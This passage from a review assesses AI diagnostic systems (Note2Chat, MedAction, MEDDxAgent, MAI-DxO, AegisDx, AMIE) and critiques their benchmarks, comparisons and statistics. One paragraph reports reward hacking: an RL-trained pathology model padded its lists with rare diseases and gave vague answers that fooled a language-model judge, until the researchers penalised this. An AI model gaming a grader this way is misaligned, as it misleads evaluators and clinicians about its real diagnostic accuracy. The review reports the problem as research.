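In *Note2Chat*, Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to question patients. They used hospital discharge notes from 4,972 patients, covering ten conditions including heart failure, pneumonia and asthma, and had a language model turn the notes into dialogues. Their base model, Qwen2.5-7B, first learned to imitate these dialogues and then its own successful interviews. In the last stage, it generated ten possible responses at each turn, and training made the highest-scoring response more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely.

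A question scored a point if it brought out a new finding from the patient's note. A diagnosis scored more if the right condition was near the top of the list, but the program multiplied that score by the share of findings the model had already obtained, so a lucky guess after two questions scored little.

| | Findings obtained | Top-1 accuracy | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 15.7% | 38.8% | 10.3 |
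| Qwen2.5-7B after training | 46.2% | 70.0% | 17.3 |
| GPT-4o | 33.2% | 49.0% | 22.9 |

Imitation alone brought accuracy to 60.8%, and scoring individual turns added the last nine points. The trained model asked fewer questions than GPT-4o and got more information from them. But the training and test patients had the same ten conditions, so the model may have learned what these diseases look like as well as how to ask about them. GPT-4o is also now an old model to compare against. Another weakness is that the scoring rewards a question for eliciting any finding in the note, even one that doesn't help distinguish between diseases.

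In the other two projects, the model chooses tests but does not question a patient. In *MedAction*, Hsu, Wang and colleagues (2026) start with the history and physical examination already done. They had seen models order tests unrelated to the diagnoses under consideration, stick to a first diagnosis or switch erratically between unrelated ones, and lose track of earlier results. To correct this, they had two stronger models work through 2,896 published cases, then trained a model with 8 billion parameters to imitate the best parts of that work.

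They selected those parts with two checks based on medical knowledge graphs, networks that link related diseases and tests. One check kept a sequence of steps only as far as the leading hypothesis was at least as close to the correct diagnosis as the model's first guess. The other removed a step if the tests ordered in it had little connection to the diagnoses the model then added or dropped. This second check comes close to measuring the use of evidence, but it does not test whether a result moved a diagnosis in the right direction.

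After training, accuracy rose from 51% to 74% on an existing benchmark (MedR-Bench) and from 46% to 69% on 300 rare-disease cases that Hsu and colleagues had collected. GPT-5.4 scored 81% and 82% without this training. A clinician who did not know which model was which reviewed 100 of the rare cases and judged 18% of the trained model's tests redundant, down from 49%.

Earlier, Hsu and colleagues had tried training on ideal sequences reconstructed from the case reports, but accuracy did not improve. Every test in those sequences was available and informative, and the model got stuck when tests in an actual search were not.

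Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, worked on pathology, where the model starts with a short history and a description of tissue under the microscope. It lists possible diagnoses and requests laboratory tests, a simulator supplies the results, and the model then gives a final diagnosis. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, and training strengthens those that earn a higher reward. Here the main reward depends on the position i of the correct diagnosis in a list of n:

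Reward = e^(−i/τ) / (e^(−1/τ) + e^(−2/τ) + … + e^(−n/τ))

The setting τ controls how much the length of the list affects the reward. At τ = 0.8, which Hua and colleagues used for the initial list, a list with only the correct diagnosis earns a reward of 1. Adding a wrong diagnosis below it lowers the reward to 0.78, and putting the wrong one first lowers it to 0.22. Unlike top-k accuracy, this reward penalizes padding the list with wrong diagnoses.

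The model still cheated by adding rare diseases to the list in every case and by giving diagnoses so vague that the language model acting as judge accepted them as matches. In response, Hua and colleagues penalized contradictions and answers that would fit the known wrong diagnoses equally well.

Their trained model, based on Qwen2.5-7B, included the right diagnosis in its initial list in 64.8% of cases and ranked it first at the end in 38.2%. They compare it with the untrained Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model from the same family, which scored 49.3% and 31.4%. This comparison does not measure how much training improved the 7B model. A cleaner comparison is with the same 7B model trained on a plain right-or-wrong reward for the diagnosis, which scored 62.4% and 31.4%, so the graded reward helped mainly with the final diagnosis.

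It is less clear that the model learned to choose better tests. A set of tests that could distinguish the listed diseases earned a bonus of only 0.1, while the diagnosis could earn up to 1. GPT-5 judged the trained model's requests more plausible than those of general-purpose models, but a plausible test would not necessarily change the diagnosis.

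## MEDDxAgent, MAI-DxO and other systems of several agents

Some developers leave the model unchanged and divide the work of diagnosis among several agents, which are often copies of one language model with different instructions. One agent might question the patient while another searches the literature and a third ranks the diagnoses. An orchestrator selects which agent acts next and keeps the shared record. If the agents together diagnose better than the model alone, the division of labour may be the reason, but they may also have had more information, clearer instructions or more computation.

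### How MEDDxAgent divides the work

Rose and colleagues built MEDDxAgent from four components:

- **DDxDriver**, the orchestrator, keeps the patient's profile and the current differential, writes instructions for the other components, logs every step and decides when to stop.
- **The history-taking simulator** contains two language models. One plays the doctor, and the other is a simulated patient with access to the complete case file.
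- **The knowledge-retrieval agent** turns a request into at most three search terms, searches Wikipedia or PubMed (a database of medical research) and summarises what it finds.
- **The diagnosis-strategy agent** ranks the ten most likely diseases. DDxDriver can give it the records of five other patients together with their diagnoses, and can choose the five who most resemble the current patient.

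The other three components communicate only with DDxDriver, which works in a repeating cycle of thought, action and observation. It writes out what the evidence so far suggests in the thought step. The action is an instruction to one of the components, such as a list of topics to raise with the patient. The observation is whatever that component sends back, which DDxDriver uses in its next thought.

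DDxDriver can run this cycle in a fixed or a dynamic order. In the fixed order, it calls the history-taking simulator, then the retrieval agent, then the diagnosis agent, and repeats the round up to three times. In the dynamic order, it chooses the next component after each observation. For instance, if an article suggests a disease not yet considered, DDxDriver can ask the patient another question.

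Two features of the set-up make the task easier than a real consultation. The simulated patient answers "I don't know" when its file does not mention a symptom, which avoids the misleading denials that Johri and colleagues found in their simulated patient. The system also receives a list of every disease in the dataset and is told that the patient cannot have anything else. The list has 49 entries for respiratory complaints, 394 for skin disease and 102 for rare diseases. A real doctor has to think of the disease unaided, and Groves and colleagues found that this skill distinguished experienced family physicians from residents.

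### A nine-year-old with shortness of breath

The paper illustrates the system with a synthetic case from DDxPlus. The system's only information at the start is that the patient is a nine-year-old girl who is short of breath.

1. *History.* DDxDriver sets topics for a conversation of up to five turns, beginning with when the breathlessness started and whether she has other symptoms. The simulated patient replies that it started a few days ago and is getting worse, and that she has a whooping cough. DDxDriver adds this to her profile.
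2. *Retrieval.* DDxDriver requests the symptoms of whooping cough, bronchiolitis (an infection of the small airways) and bronchospasm (a tightening of the airways, as in asthma). The retrieval agent searches PubMed and summarises the results.
3. *Diagnosis.* DDxDriver tells the diagnosis agent to add these three diseases to the differential. It also supplies similar patients, including a four-year-old girl with breathlessness and a whooping cough who had croup, a viral infection that narrows the upper airway.
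4. *First differential.* The agent ranks whooping cough first, croup second and bronchospasm third.
5. *Later rounds.* The cycle repeats. In the last differential, croup is first, which is correct, and whooping cough has dropped to second.

The patient's phrase "whooping cough" describes a sound, but it is also the name of a disease, and the first search and the first differential both favoured that disease. In the part of the log that Rose and colleagues print, croup first appears in the record of the four-year-old, not in the search or the instructions to the diagnosis agent. The system may therefore have reached the correct diagnosis by matching the girl to an earlier patient, one of the two kinds of pattern recognition that Elstein and Schwarz describe in doctors. The printed log leaves out the middle rounds, so a reader can't tell what moved croup to the top of the differential.

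Rose and colleagues call MEDDxAgent explainable because it records every thought, instruction and result. The log helps people find mistakes because it shows what each component received and returned, but it does not prove that the written thoughts produced the differential. An experimenter could test this by deleting the four-year-old's record and running the case again. If croup then fell down the list, the record had mattered more than the medical reasoning in the log.

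### Which parts of MEDDxAgent helped

Rose and colleagues tested MEDDxAgent on 100 patients from each of DDxPlus, iCRAFT-MD (skin disease) and RareBench (rare diseases, with cases from Europe, Canada and China). They used GPT-4o and the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. All three models are now old, so the accuracy figures are a poor guide to what current systems could achieve. The comparisons between different arrangements of the same model are more useful.

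In the first experiments, the models received each patient's complete profile and diagnosed in a single step. GPT-4o ranked the right disease first for 69% of the DDxPlus patients, and searching PubMed left this unchanged. Seeing five similar patients raised it to 96%. The smallest Llama model improved even more, from 45% to 97%. Since it did as well as a much stronger model, both probably drew their answers mostly from the examples. DDxPlus has so many patients and so few diseases that almost any patient will closely resemble several others who have the same diagnosis.

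Seeing examples of similar patients also helped GPT-4o on RareBench, where its accuracy rose from 46% to 79%. On iCRAFT-MD, where the skin disease cases have less in common, accuracy fell from 68% to 62% with the examples. Rose and colleagues therefore left them out for skin disease and asked the diagnosis agent to reason step by step instead.

In the interactive experiments, the system started with the patient's age, sex and chief complaint (on RareBench, with nothing) and had to ask for the rest. The table gives GPT-4o's top-1 accuracy.

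| Arrangement | DDxPlus | iCRAFT-MD | RareBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis agent, no questions | 27% | 18% | 11% |
| 5 questions, history-taking only | 45% | 40% | 11% |
| 5 questions and retrieval agent | 52% | 49% | 40% |
| 5 questions and diagnosis agent | 72% | 40% | 50% |
| 5 questions and both agents | 74% | 52% | 51% |
| 15 questions, history-taking only | 69% | 46% | 36% |
| 15 questions and both agents, in three rounds | 86% | 54% | 50% |

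Rose and colleagues report a gain of more than ten percentage points in top-1 accuracy. With GPT-4o, the full system achieves this over history-taking alone at 15 questions on two of the three datasets, gaining 17 points on DDxPlus and 14 on RareBench, but 8 on iCRAFT-MD. With the smallest Llama model, the same comparison shows gains of 18 points on DDxPlus and 1 on iCRAFT-MD, and a loss of 4 on RareBench.

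Much of the gain seems to come from the similar patients. On DDxPlus, the diagnosis agent raised accuracy from 45% to 72% after five questions, and the retrieval agent added only two points. Across the three datasets, GPT-4o with both agents beat GPT-4o with the better single agent by one to three points, or one to three patients out of 100, which is hardly any evidence that combining the agents helped. Results for the larger Llama model were more mixed. With both agents, it scored 11 points higher than with the better single agent on DDxPlus and 10 points higher on RareBench, but 5 points lower on iCRAFT-MD.

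On RareBench, the retrieval agent appears to have raised accuracy from 11% to 40% in conversation, which is puzzling because searching the literature had made little difference when GPT-4o had the complete profile. DDxDriver may be part of the explanation, because it can steer the questions and rewrites the answers as an orderly profile. Johri and colleagues, and Li and colleagues, both found that rewriting a dialogue this way can help a model use it.

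Repeating the round improved GPT-4o's accuracy on DDxPlus from 74% to 86%, but hardly changed it on iCRAFT-MD. On RareBench, accuracy rose to 56% after two rounds and fell back to 50% after three. Each round also added five more answers from the patient, so the improvement may not have come from revising the differential. Rose and colleagues point out that their progress score was always positive in the fixed order. But this includes the smallest Llama model on RareBench, where the correct disease's average rank was slightly worse after three rounds (8.56) than in the one-round test (8.47). The two figures probably come from separate runs, and the three-round run must have started from a worse list.

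On DDxPlus, GPT-4o scored 96% when given complete profiles and similar patients, so having to ask questions lowered the interactive system's score by ten points, to 86%. The paper also notes that 86% is higher than the 69% GPT-4o achieved with complete profiles, but GPT-4o was not given similar patients in that test.

### Letting the orchestrator choose the order

After three rounds, the fixed order was more accurate than the dynamic one in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. The exception was the smallest Llama model on RareBench, which reached 18% accuracy in the dynamic order and 7% in the fixed one. For GPT-4o, accuracy differed by only two to five percentage points. The fixed order was also 1.2 to 1.7 times faster.

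When the Llama models could choose the next step, they often asked the patient redundant questions instead of consulting the literature or updating the differential. The fixed order prevented this by running every component once in each round. Its advantage may therefore come from using all the components rather than from their order. Rose and colleagues could test this by running the same components in a different fixed order, for example with a differential before the first question.

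That order would be closer to what clinicians do. In MEDDxAgent, the diagnosis agent produces its first list only after five questions, whereas the doctors in Gruppen's study often had the right diagnosis from the chief complaint alone. DDxDriver may base its first topics on some hypotheses, but its opening questions to the nine-year-old would suit almost any complaint.

In the RareBench logs, the examples of similar patients also sometimes led the system to rank a more common disease above the correct, rarer one, a risk doctors also run when they diagnose by comparing patients with earlier cases.

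### A panel of doctors played by one model

MAI-DxO, Microsoft's diagnostic system, divides the work by role. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, described an early version in which a single language model plays all five members of a panel:

- **Dr. Hypothesis** lists the three most likely conditions with their probabilities and updates them after each finding.
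- **Dr. Test-Chooser** selects up to three tests per round that best separate the leading hypotheses.
- **Dr. Challenger** looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and suggests tests that could disprove it.
- **Dr. Stewardship** proposes cheaper tests where they would be just as informative and vetoes expensive ones that would reveal little.
- **Dr. Checklist** makes sure that the names of tests are valid and that the panel's reasoning is consistent.

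After a debate, the panel asks questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis. The roles closely match the textbook account of hypothetico-deductive reasoning, and Dr. Challenger is meant to prevent premature closure. As with AMIE, the developers, rather than the model, chose the stages.

Dr. Hypothesis, a language model, is instructed to update probabilities "in a Bayesian manner", but the system doesn't calculate them separately. Whether a positive test moves a probability from 20% to 43% or to 80% therefore depends on the model.

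### The gatekeeper and the price of a test

The panel gets its information from a gatekeeper instead of a patient. The gatekeeper is a language model that has the complete case, including the diagnosis, and releases a finding only when the panel asks for it. The cases come from a *New England Journal of Medicine* series of difficult diagnoses. One begins with a 29-year-old woman in hospital with a sore throat and swelling and bleeding around a tonsil. The panel could ask whether she has travelled recently or order a chest scan, but the gatekeeper would turn down a request as vague as "blood work".

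Many requests concern tests that the original doctors never ran. At first the gatekeeper reported these as unavailable, but Nori and colleagues realised that this signalled that the panel was on the wrong track, so they had the gatekeeper generate a result consistent with the rest of the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, flagged eight as possibly inappropriate and concluded that none revealed the diagnosis.

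The gatekeeper's invented results could still be tidier than real ones. Because it has access to the diagnosis, it may rarely produce the misleading shadow on a scan or the borderline blood value that sends doctors in the wrong direction. It also answers questions about the history in clinical language. MAI-DxO therefore has to choose what to ask but, unlike AMIE, does not have to interpret answers from a patient who is vague, frightened or forgetful.

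Nori and colleagues also put a price on each investigation. A visit costs $300, and tests cost what a large American health system charged for them in 2023. Consecutive questions count as one visit, so further questions are free until the panel orders a test. This encourages a system that tracks its spending to take a thorough history first.

The researchers describe one patient for whom the panel did better than OpenAI's o3 model working alone. He was in hospital for alcohol withdrawal and had drunk hand sanitiser. o3 suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan and an EEG, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in a hospital from the first round, and asked the patient about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests. He admitted drinking it, and a blood test confirmed it, at a total cost of $795. The researchers chose this case from those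 where the panel and o3 had disagreed, so it does not show how often the panel does better.

In that first version, the panel raised o3's accuracy only from 78.6% to 81.9%, which was not a statistically significant difference. The clearer benefit was a drop in cost from $7,850 to $4,735 per case. With a budget limit, the system diagnosed 79.9% of cases correctly at about $2,400 per case. The 21 generalist physicians in the study diagnosed 20% correctly at $2,963, but they could not look anything up, and the researchers had asked them to complete as many cases as possible.

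### MAI-DxO against physicians

Microsoft published a newer evaluation of MAI-DxO in *Science* in October 2026. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system diagnosed 83% of the very hard journal cases correctly, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80%, compared with 47% for the physicians.

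The physicians could use textbooks and internet searches, whereas in 2025 they could use no references. *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, puts physicians' accuracy on the journal cases at 22% without references, so having them seems to have raised accuracy by about 14 points. But each physician worked alone, and the study included no specialists. The 36% is a fair measure of one generalist with a search engine, but a poor guide to how a hospital would do, because a generalist there would refer most of these patients or discuss them with colleagues.

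The emergency cases matter more for everyday practice. Generalists are a much more appropriate comparison for these cases, and the physicians still got about half of them wrong. However, the cases were simulated, and the physicians could not see or personally examine the patients.

### What the panel adds to the model

Microsoft also gave the underlying models the same cases with only a short, simple prompt, to find out how much of MAI-DxO's accuracy comes from the panel. The scores in this table come from Сизов (2026), *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, a Ukrainian report that draws on TechCrunch's coverage.

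| Model and cases | Alone | With the panel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, journal cases | 78.9% | about 83% |
| GPT-5.5, journal cases | 72% | almost 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, journal cases | 46.4% | almost 69% |
| GPT-5.5, emergency cases | about 85% | about 85% |

The published 83% appears to be the result for GPT-5 with the panel. On the hardest cases, GPT-5 alone would have beaten the physicians by about 43 points instead of 47, so the panel accounted for about a tenth of the lead. On the emergency cases, the panel made little or no difference with either GPT-5 or GPT-5.5. The comparison with physicians is therefore mostly evidence about the models, and only slightly about the benefit of dividing the work among agents.

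The panel reduced GPT-5's costs on the journal cases from about $8,400 to about $5,400 per case. These sums are almost certainly for visits and tests, although Сизов describes them as the cost of running the AI. In the 2025 study, running the model cost about 15 cents per case.

Microsoft attributes the small gains to accuracy having less room to rise as models approach the maximum. That explains GPT-5's results on the journal cases better than GPT-5.5's on the emergency cases, where about 15% of the diagnoses were wrong with or without the panel. The misdiagnosed cases may have lacked enough information for anyone to solve them, or the panel's advice may not have helped. Dr. Challenger's objections are most useful when the obvious diagnosis is wrong, which happens more often in cases that a journal selects for their difficulty.

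GPT-5.5 gave the oddest result. Although newer than GPT-5, it did worse alone on the journal cases but better with the panel. A likely reason is that the short prompt from the 2025 study limited its performance alone. That prompt did little more than explain how to ask questions and order tests, whereas the panel's instructions include keeping a differential, looking for contrary evidence and considering what each test would reveal. A single doctor could follow all of that advice, so giving it to GPT-5.5 alone in one prompt would test whether the panel itself matters.

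Other systems have also helped weaker models more. In the 2025 study, the panel raised the accuracy of models from several companies by an average of 11 points, with the largest gains for the weaker ones. AMIE's prescribed steps helped an older Gemini model much more than a newer one. GPT-5.5's gain of almost 15 points is the main reason to doubt that stronger models will stop benefiting from this kind of structure.

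### Clinicians' stages as a safety check

*A safety-oriented hypothetico-deductive framework for AI-assisted differential diagnosis* (Ma, Giuffrè and colleagues, 2026) presents AegisDx, a system built around the stages of clinical reasoning. Each component has a defined task and a set output format. Together, the components draw up a broad differential, screen it for dangerous conditions that a doctor must not miss, check the reasoning against medical evidence and propose the next steps. The separate screening resembles the University of Washington textbook's advice on lethal causes.

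Ma and colleagues ran the open-weight model GPT-oss-120B with and without the framework. The table shows top-3 accuracy on cases published in three journals.

| Source of the cases | Model alone | With AegisDx |
|---|---|---|
| *JAMA* | 52.1% | 59.9% |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 51.4% | 62.7% |
| *Annals of Emergency Medicine* | 68.6% | 85.7% |

AegisDx helped most with emergency cases, where Microsoft's panel had added almost nothing. The two results do not necessarily conflict. GPT-oss-120B is a weaker model than GPT-5.5 and had more room to improve. The AegisDx figures are also for top-3 accuracy, which should rise in emergency medicine when a step forces dangerous conditions onto the short list, because the correct diagnosis there is often dangerous.

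With AegisDx, the first three diagnoses included at least one must-not-miss condition in 78% of the emergency cases, up from 52%. The designers had told the system to do nearly this, so a rise was likely. Accuracy rose too, which is more reassuring because it means the dangerous conditions did not push the correct diagnosis off the list. However, the measure does not count false alarms, and investigating every patient with indigestion for a heart attack would harm some of them.

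Physicians also compared AegisDx with GPT-5 on 43 real notes from emergency departments in the Yale New Haven Health System, without knowing which system had produced which answer. They rated AegisDx safer, at 4.55 out of 5 against 4.31, a small but statistically significant difference.

AegisDx was tested on written cases and notes, so it could recommend questions but not ask them, and could check its hypotheses only against findings that somebody else had collected. The results suggest that checking a differential systematically is useful, but the tests did not measure whether the framework would ask a patient good questions.

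### One model with the same computation

A multi-agent system usually makes many more language model calls per case than the single model it is compared with. Extra attempts can raise accuracy even if the agents don't divide the work. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and its attempts at a case are independent of each other. If it makes five attempts and gives the answer reached by at least three of them, it will be right in about 68% of cases. A panel of agents that used the same model and scored 68% would have done no better than this majority vote.

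However, a model's mistakes are seldom independent. A model that lacks the knowledge to recognise a disease will probably miss it every time. In the extreme case, a model that gets the same 60 patients out of 100 right at every attempt will still score 60% after a vote. The benefit of repetition therefore has to be measured for each model and set of cases.

In the 2025 study of MAI-DxO, Nori and colleagues ran several panels on the same case and had another panel choose the final diagnosis. Accuracy rose from 81.9% with one panel to 85.5%. This gain of 3.6 points was about as large as the 3.3 points that a single panel had added to o3. To show whether the panel's roles improve accuracy, the study would also have needed to run o3 alone several times, with a final step to choose among its diagnoses. If that also reached about 85%, the roles would have contributed little to accuracy, though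 they might still save money on tests.

A fair comparison for MEDDxAgent would also have to give a single model the same information as the agents. That model could conduct the whole interview, receive the same five similar patient cases and the same articles, and have as much text for reasoning as all the agents combined. Rose and colleagues compared the full system with versions that lacked an agent, but removing the diagnosis agent on DDxPlus or RareBench also removed the similar cases, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of a specialist agent from that of the information it received.

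Dividing the work among agents can have practical advantages that accuracy does not measure. In the video version of AMIE, one agent can reply to the patient at once while another reasons for longer. Separate components are also easier to replace, and an error is easier to trace when each has its own inputs and outputs. But dividing the work adds delay and computation, which Rose and colleagues list among MEDDxAgent's limitations.

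### When the agents agree on a wrong answer

Agreement among doctors is good evidence for a diagnosis when they reach it independently, but agents that pass their conclusions to each other are not independent. In the first round of the nine-year-old's case, DDxDriver's hypothesis was whooping cough, so the retrieval agent looked up whooping cough and the diagnosis agent ranked it first. Three components seemed to support the diagnosis, but the second and third were following the first. Even if the search returned a perfect description of the disease, it could have made the mistake worse by adding support for a wrong hypothesis.

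MAI-DxO's panel includes Dr. Challenger, a role meant to break this kind of agreement. When Nori and colleagues read cases where the panel and o3 alone disagreed, they found that the panel often looked for evidence against its leading diagnosis and changed course, while o3 seemed to stick with its first diagnosis. But the same model plays Dr. Challenger and Dr. Hypothesis, so Dr. Challenger can point out a finding that doesn't fit but can't suggest a disease the model hasn't learned about. Dr. Hypothesis also keeps only three conditions on its list, so the panel may order no tests for a fourth until one of the others drops out.

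A challenger can also talk the panel out of a correct diagnosis. Final accuracy combines the corrections and the new mistakes, so a panel that corrected ten mistakes and introduced eight would look almost the same as one that corrected two and introduced none. Researchers could distinguish them by recording each agent's diagnosis before it sees the others' answers, then counting how often the debate changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one and how often the reverse.

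## Studies with real patients

An actor in an OSCE plays a patient whose diagnosis was chosen in advance. A real patient who books an appointment for a sore knee may have no condition a doctor can identify, or may be more worried about something else. Few researchers have let a language model question real patients. In the most detailed study, Brodeur and colleagues tested AMIE at Healthcare Associates, a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They released their results in March 2026, and *The Lancet* published a peer-reviewed version in October.

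### Who took part

The practice has about 40,000 patients. During the study, which ran from April to November 2025, it scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits, which are prompt appointments for new problems. Triage staff had already decided that the participants did not need emergency care. Participants had to be adults with a single complaint, be existing patients of the practice, have English as their primary language, and own a laptop or desktop computer. The researchers excluded patients known to be pregnant, as the hospital's ethics board required, and anyone booked for a mental health problem, because nobody had tested AMIE on psychiatric cases. They paid participants $25 each and raised this to $50 when recruitment went slowly.

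| Stage | Patients |
|---|---|
| Agreed by phone to take part | 140 |
| Signed the consent form and began the session | 114 |
| Finished the chat | 100 |
| Attended the appointment and entered the analysis | 98 |

Of the 14 people who began but did not finish, seven had technical problems or departed from the protocol, and system failures ended the sessions of five others. The remaining two revealed a concern about pregnancy or mental health during the chat. Screening was meant to exclude such patients, but it relied on the reason for the visit in the clinic's records, which was not what these two really wanted to discuss. A clinic using such a system unsupervised would have to expect some patients to get through screening in this way.

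The 98 patients accounted for about 7% of the urgent care visits and were younger than the clinic's usual patients. About half were under 50, whereas people over 60 made more than half of all urgent visits. Supervisors noticed that older patients often needed longer, because they typed slowly and had more medicines and past illnesses to report. The study therefore probably overstates how easy AMIE would be for the clinic's patients as a whole to use.

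### The chat and the visit

Patients chatted with AMIE by text from home up to five days before their appointment. One of seven supervising physicians watched each chat on a video call while the patient shared their screen. The supervisor kept their camera and microphone off, but had instructions to interrupt if the patient might harm themselves or others, if the chat caused the patient serious distress, if there was potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterwards the supervisor answered the patient's questions and corrected anything AMIE had got wrong.

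A different clinician then saw the patient in person or by telehealth. Attending physicians, who are fully qualified doctors, were scheduled for 62 of the 100 visits, residents for 26 and nurse practitioners for 12. This clinician received a summary and the transcript, which included AMIE's list of possible diagnoses. The researchers withheld AMIE's management plan from both patient and clinician so they could later compare it with the clinician's own.

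Before the main study, the team ran a pilot with ten patients and paused to read the transcripts. They found no reason to change the protocol.

### What zero safety stops can show

No supervisor stopped a chat. How reassuring this is depends on how often a dangerous system would have got through 100 chats by luck. If a proportion p of all chats needed stopping, the probability of seeing none in 100 would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰:

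- If 1% needed stopping: 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%
- If 3% needed stopping: 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5%
- If 5% needed stopping: 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%

By the usual statistical convention, the absence of stops is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3% of chats needing to be stopped. Even if the true rate were 1%, a study of this size would see no stops more than a third of the time. At that rate, about 15 chats would have needed stopping across the clinic's 1,452 urgent visits. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1% would take roughly 3,000 chats without a stop.

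The calculation also assumes that future patients resemble these ones. No one in the study went on to emergency care, so AMIE's ability to recognise an emergency in a real patient remains untested. Brodeur and colleagues point out that knowing a physician was watching probably discouraged patients from pushing the system with theories from the internet. A supervisor would also stop a conversation only if something worried them at the time, and a smooth conversation in which AMIE overlooked a dangerous condition might not have worried anyone, especially with a doctor's appointment already booked.

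Smaller interventions are more informative, but the published counts differ. The preprint describes three. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient did not have. Another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, a news report on the *Lancet* version, mentions one hallucination and five conversations in which clinical information was added. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) says supervisors corrected or added to "as many as six" chats. The total would be five if the hallucination occurred in one of the chats with added information.

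The misdated operation is presumably the hallucination in both versions, so they differ on whether supervisors added information twice or five times. A broader definition of an addition could explain the difference, but this is a guess. Six is the more cautious figure and comes from coverage of the later, peer-reviewed version. Six in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 13%.

Of these interventions, advice about when to seek emergency care matters more than correcting the wrong date, which the provider could have spotted in the patient's records. A patient may need the advice before the appointment, which could be up to five days away. Evaluators in the video study with patient actors had also found consultations in which AMIE left out this advice.

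One provider later rated the chat "somewhat harmful". According to Hits Radio, AMIE had listed cancer as a possible diagnosis and the patient became anxious. A list can cause that kind of harm even when it is medically sound. A doctor can keep an unlikely cancer in mind and not mention it until there is a reason to, but AMIE showed the patient its list before anyone had examined them.

### How often AMIE listed the diagnosis

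Eight weeks after each visit, three internists reviewed the patient's chart, including any later test results and specialists' notes, and settled on a reference diagnosis without seeing AMIE's output. Two of them then judged whether AMIE had listed it.

| Position of the reference diagnosis | Patients (of 98) | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55 | 56% | 46–66% |
| Among the first three | 73 | 75% | 66–83% |
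| Among the first seven | 88 | 90% | 84–96% |

By this standard, AMIE's first diagnosis was wrong for 43 patients. With actors on video, a different version of AMIE had put the right diagnosis first in 91% of cases. The systems and cases differ too much for the gap to measure the effect of real patients, but it is a reason not to assume that accuracy with actors will carry over to a clinic.

The figures also depend on how good the reference diagnoses are. A laboratory test, scan or other diagnostic test confirmed 46 of them. The other 52 rested only on the judgement of a provider or specialist. This is normal in primary care, where many complaints go away by themselves and testing everyone would be wasteful. But for more than half the patients, "correct" meant agreeing with a clinician, who in many cases had received AMIE's list beforehand.

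The reviewers could not see AMIE's list, but it could still affect their judgment by influencing the provider's diagnosis. For example, AMIE puts Lyme disease first for the invented patient from the description of its phases, a woman with a round red patch behind her knee. Her provider reads the transcript, looks at the patch and agrees. Doctors usually diagnose early Lyme disease from the rash, so the provider orders no test and prescribes an antibiotic. Eight weeks later, the reviewers find "Lyme disease" in the chart, and AMIE gets credit for a correct first diagnosis. If the patch was really a reaction to an insect bite, it would have faded anyway and the chart would look the same.

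AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher for the 52 patients without a confirming test than for the 46 with one, but the difference was not statistically significant and may be due to chance. If the difference is real, AMIE's list may have influenced some of the untested diagnoses, or doctors may order fewer tests for conditions that are easy to recognise. Accuracy remained high in the tested group, which is the best evidence in the study that AMIE's lists were good in their own right. The list may still have had some influence in that group, since a provider who had read it may have chosen tests to look for conditions on it.

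### The comparison with the clinic's providers

Brodeur and colleagues also had physicians compare AMIE's differentials and management plans with the providers'. Three internists from a group of eight rated each case without being told which differential and plan were AMIE's. They rated the differentials about equally good (P = 0.6). Their ratings showed no significant difference in how appropriate (P = 0.1) or safe (P = 1.0) the plans were, but they rated the providers' plans as more practical (P = 0.003) and cost-effective (P = 0.004).

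The researchers tested five questions and applied a Bonferroni correction, which guards against chance findings by multiplying each P value by the number of tests, up to a maximum of 1. The value of exactly 1.0 for safety suggests that the published figures include this correction. If so, the uncorrected P value for appropriateness was about 0.02. The plans would then look less evenly matched than "no significant difference" implies, though the evidence of a difference would still not be strong.

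A bigger problem is that the two sides were not independent. The provider had access to AMIE's interview and diagnoses, and could also ask more questions, examine the patient and consult the medical record. AMIE had only the chat, which took place up to five days earlier. Symptoms can change in that time, and one of the two patients who missed their appointments had already recovered.

This affects the comparison in several ways:

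- The extra information should have made the providers' differentials better, so AMIE did well to match them.
- Providers could have adopted conditions from AMIE's list, which would make the two differentials look alike whatever each side could have done alone.
- The researchers took the providers' differentials from the patients' charts. A busy doctor may write down only the leading diagnosis, so the charts probably understate what the providers considered.

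The first of these makes AMIE look worse than it is, the second hides any difference in either direction, and the third makes AMIE look better than it is. Nobody can tell how far these effects cancel out, so the equal ratings are weak evidence of whether AMIE diagnoses as well as a primary care doctor.

Providers' survey answers suggest that AMIE did influence them. In 25 of the 44 visits for which a provider had seen AMIE's material and returned a survey, the provider thought the chat had definitely or probably changed what they did. In another 16 visits, providers said they had not had a chance to look at the material. Comparing the differentials for only those 16 visits would remove the most direct influence, but 16 patients are too few to detect anything other than a very large difference.

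Even those visits would not be fully independent, because AMIE had already interviewed the patients. Providers said that patients arrived with a coherent account of the problem. A patient who has already worked out when the pain began and what makes it worse is easier to diagnose. To measure what providers can do without AMIE, researchers would need a group of patients who had never used it.

The providers' advantage on cost and practicality is easier to interpret. AMIE could not examine patients or see their earlier test results, so it made sense for it to consider more diagnoses and recommend more tests. Brodeur and colleagues suggest this explanation and expect AMIE to improve with access to records and images. They also acknowledge that the cost and practicality of its recommendations need further work. The study can't separate the effect of missing information from a weakness in how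 AMIE plans care. Evaluators could test this by giving AMIE the provider's examination findings and the patient's record, then rating its plan again.

### Whether the chat helped

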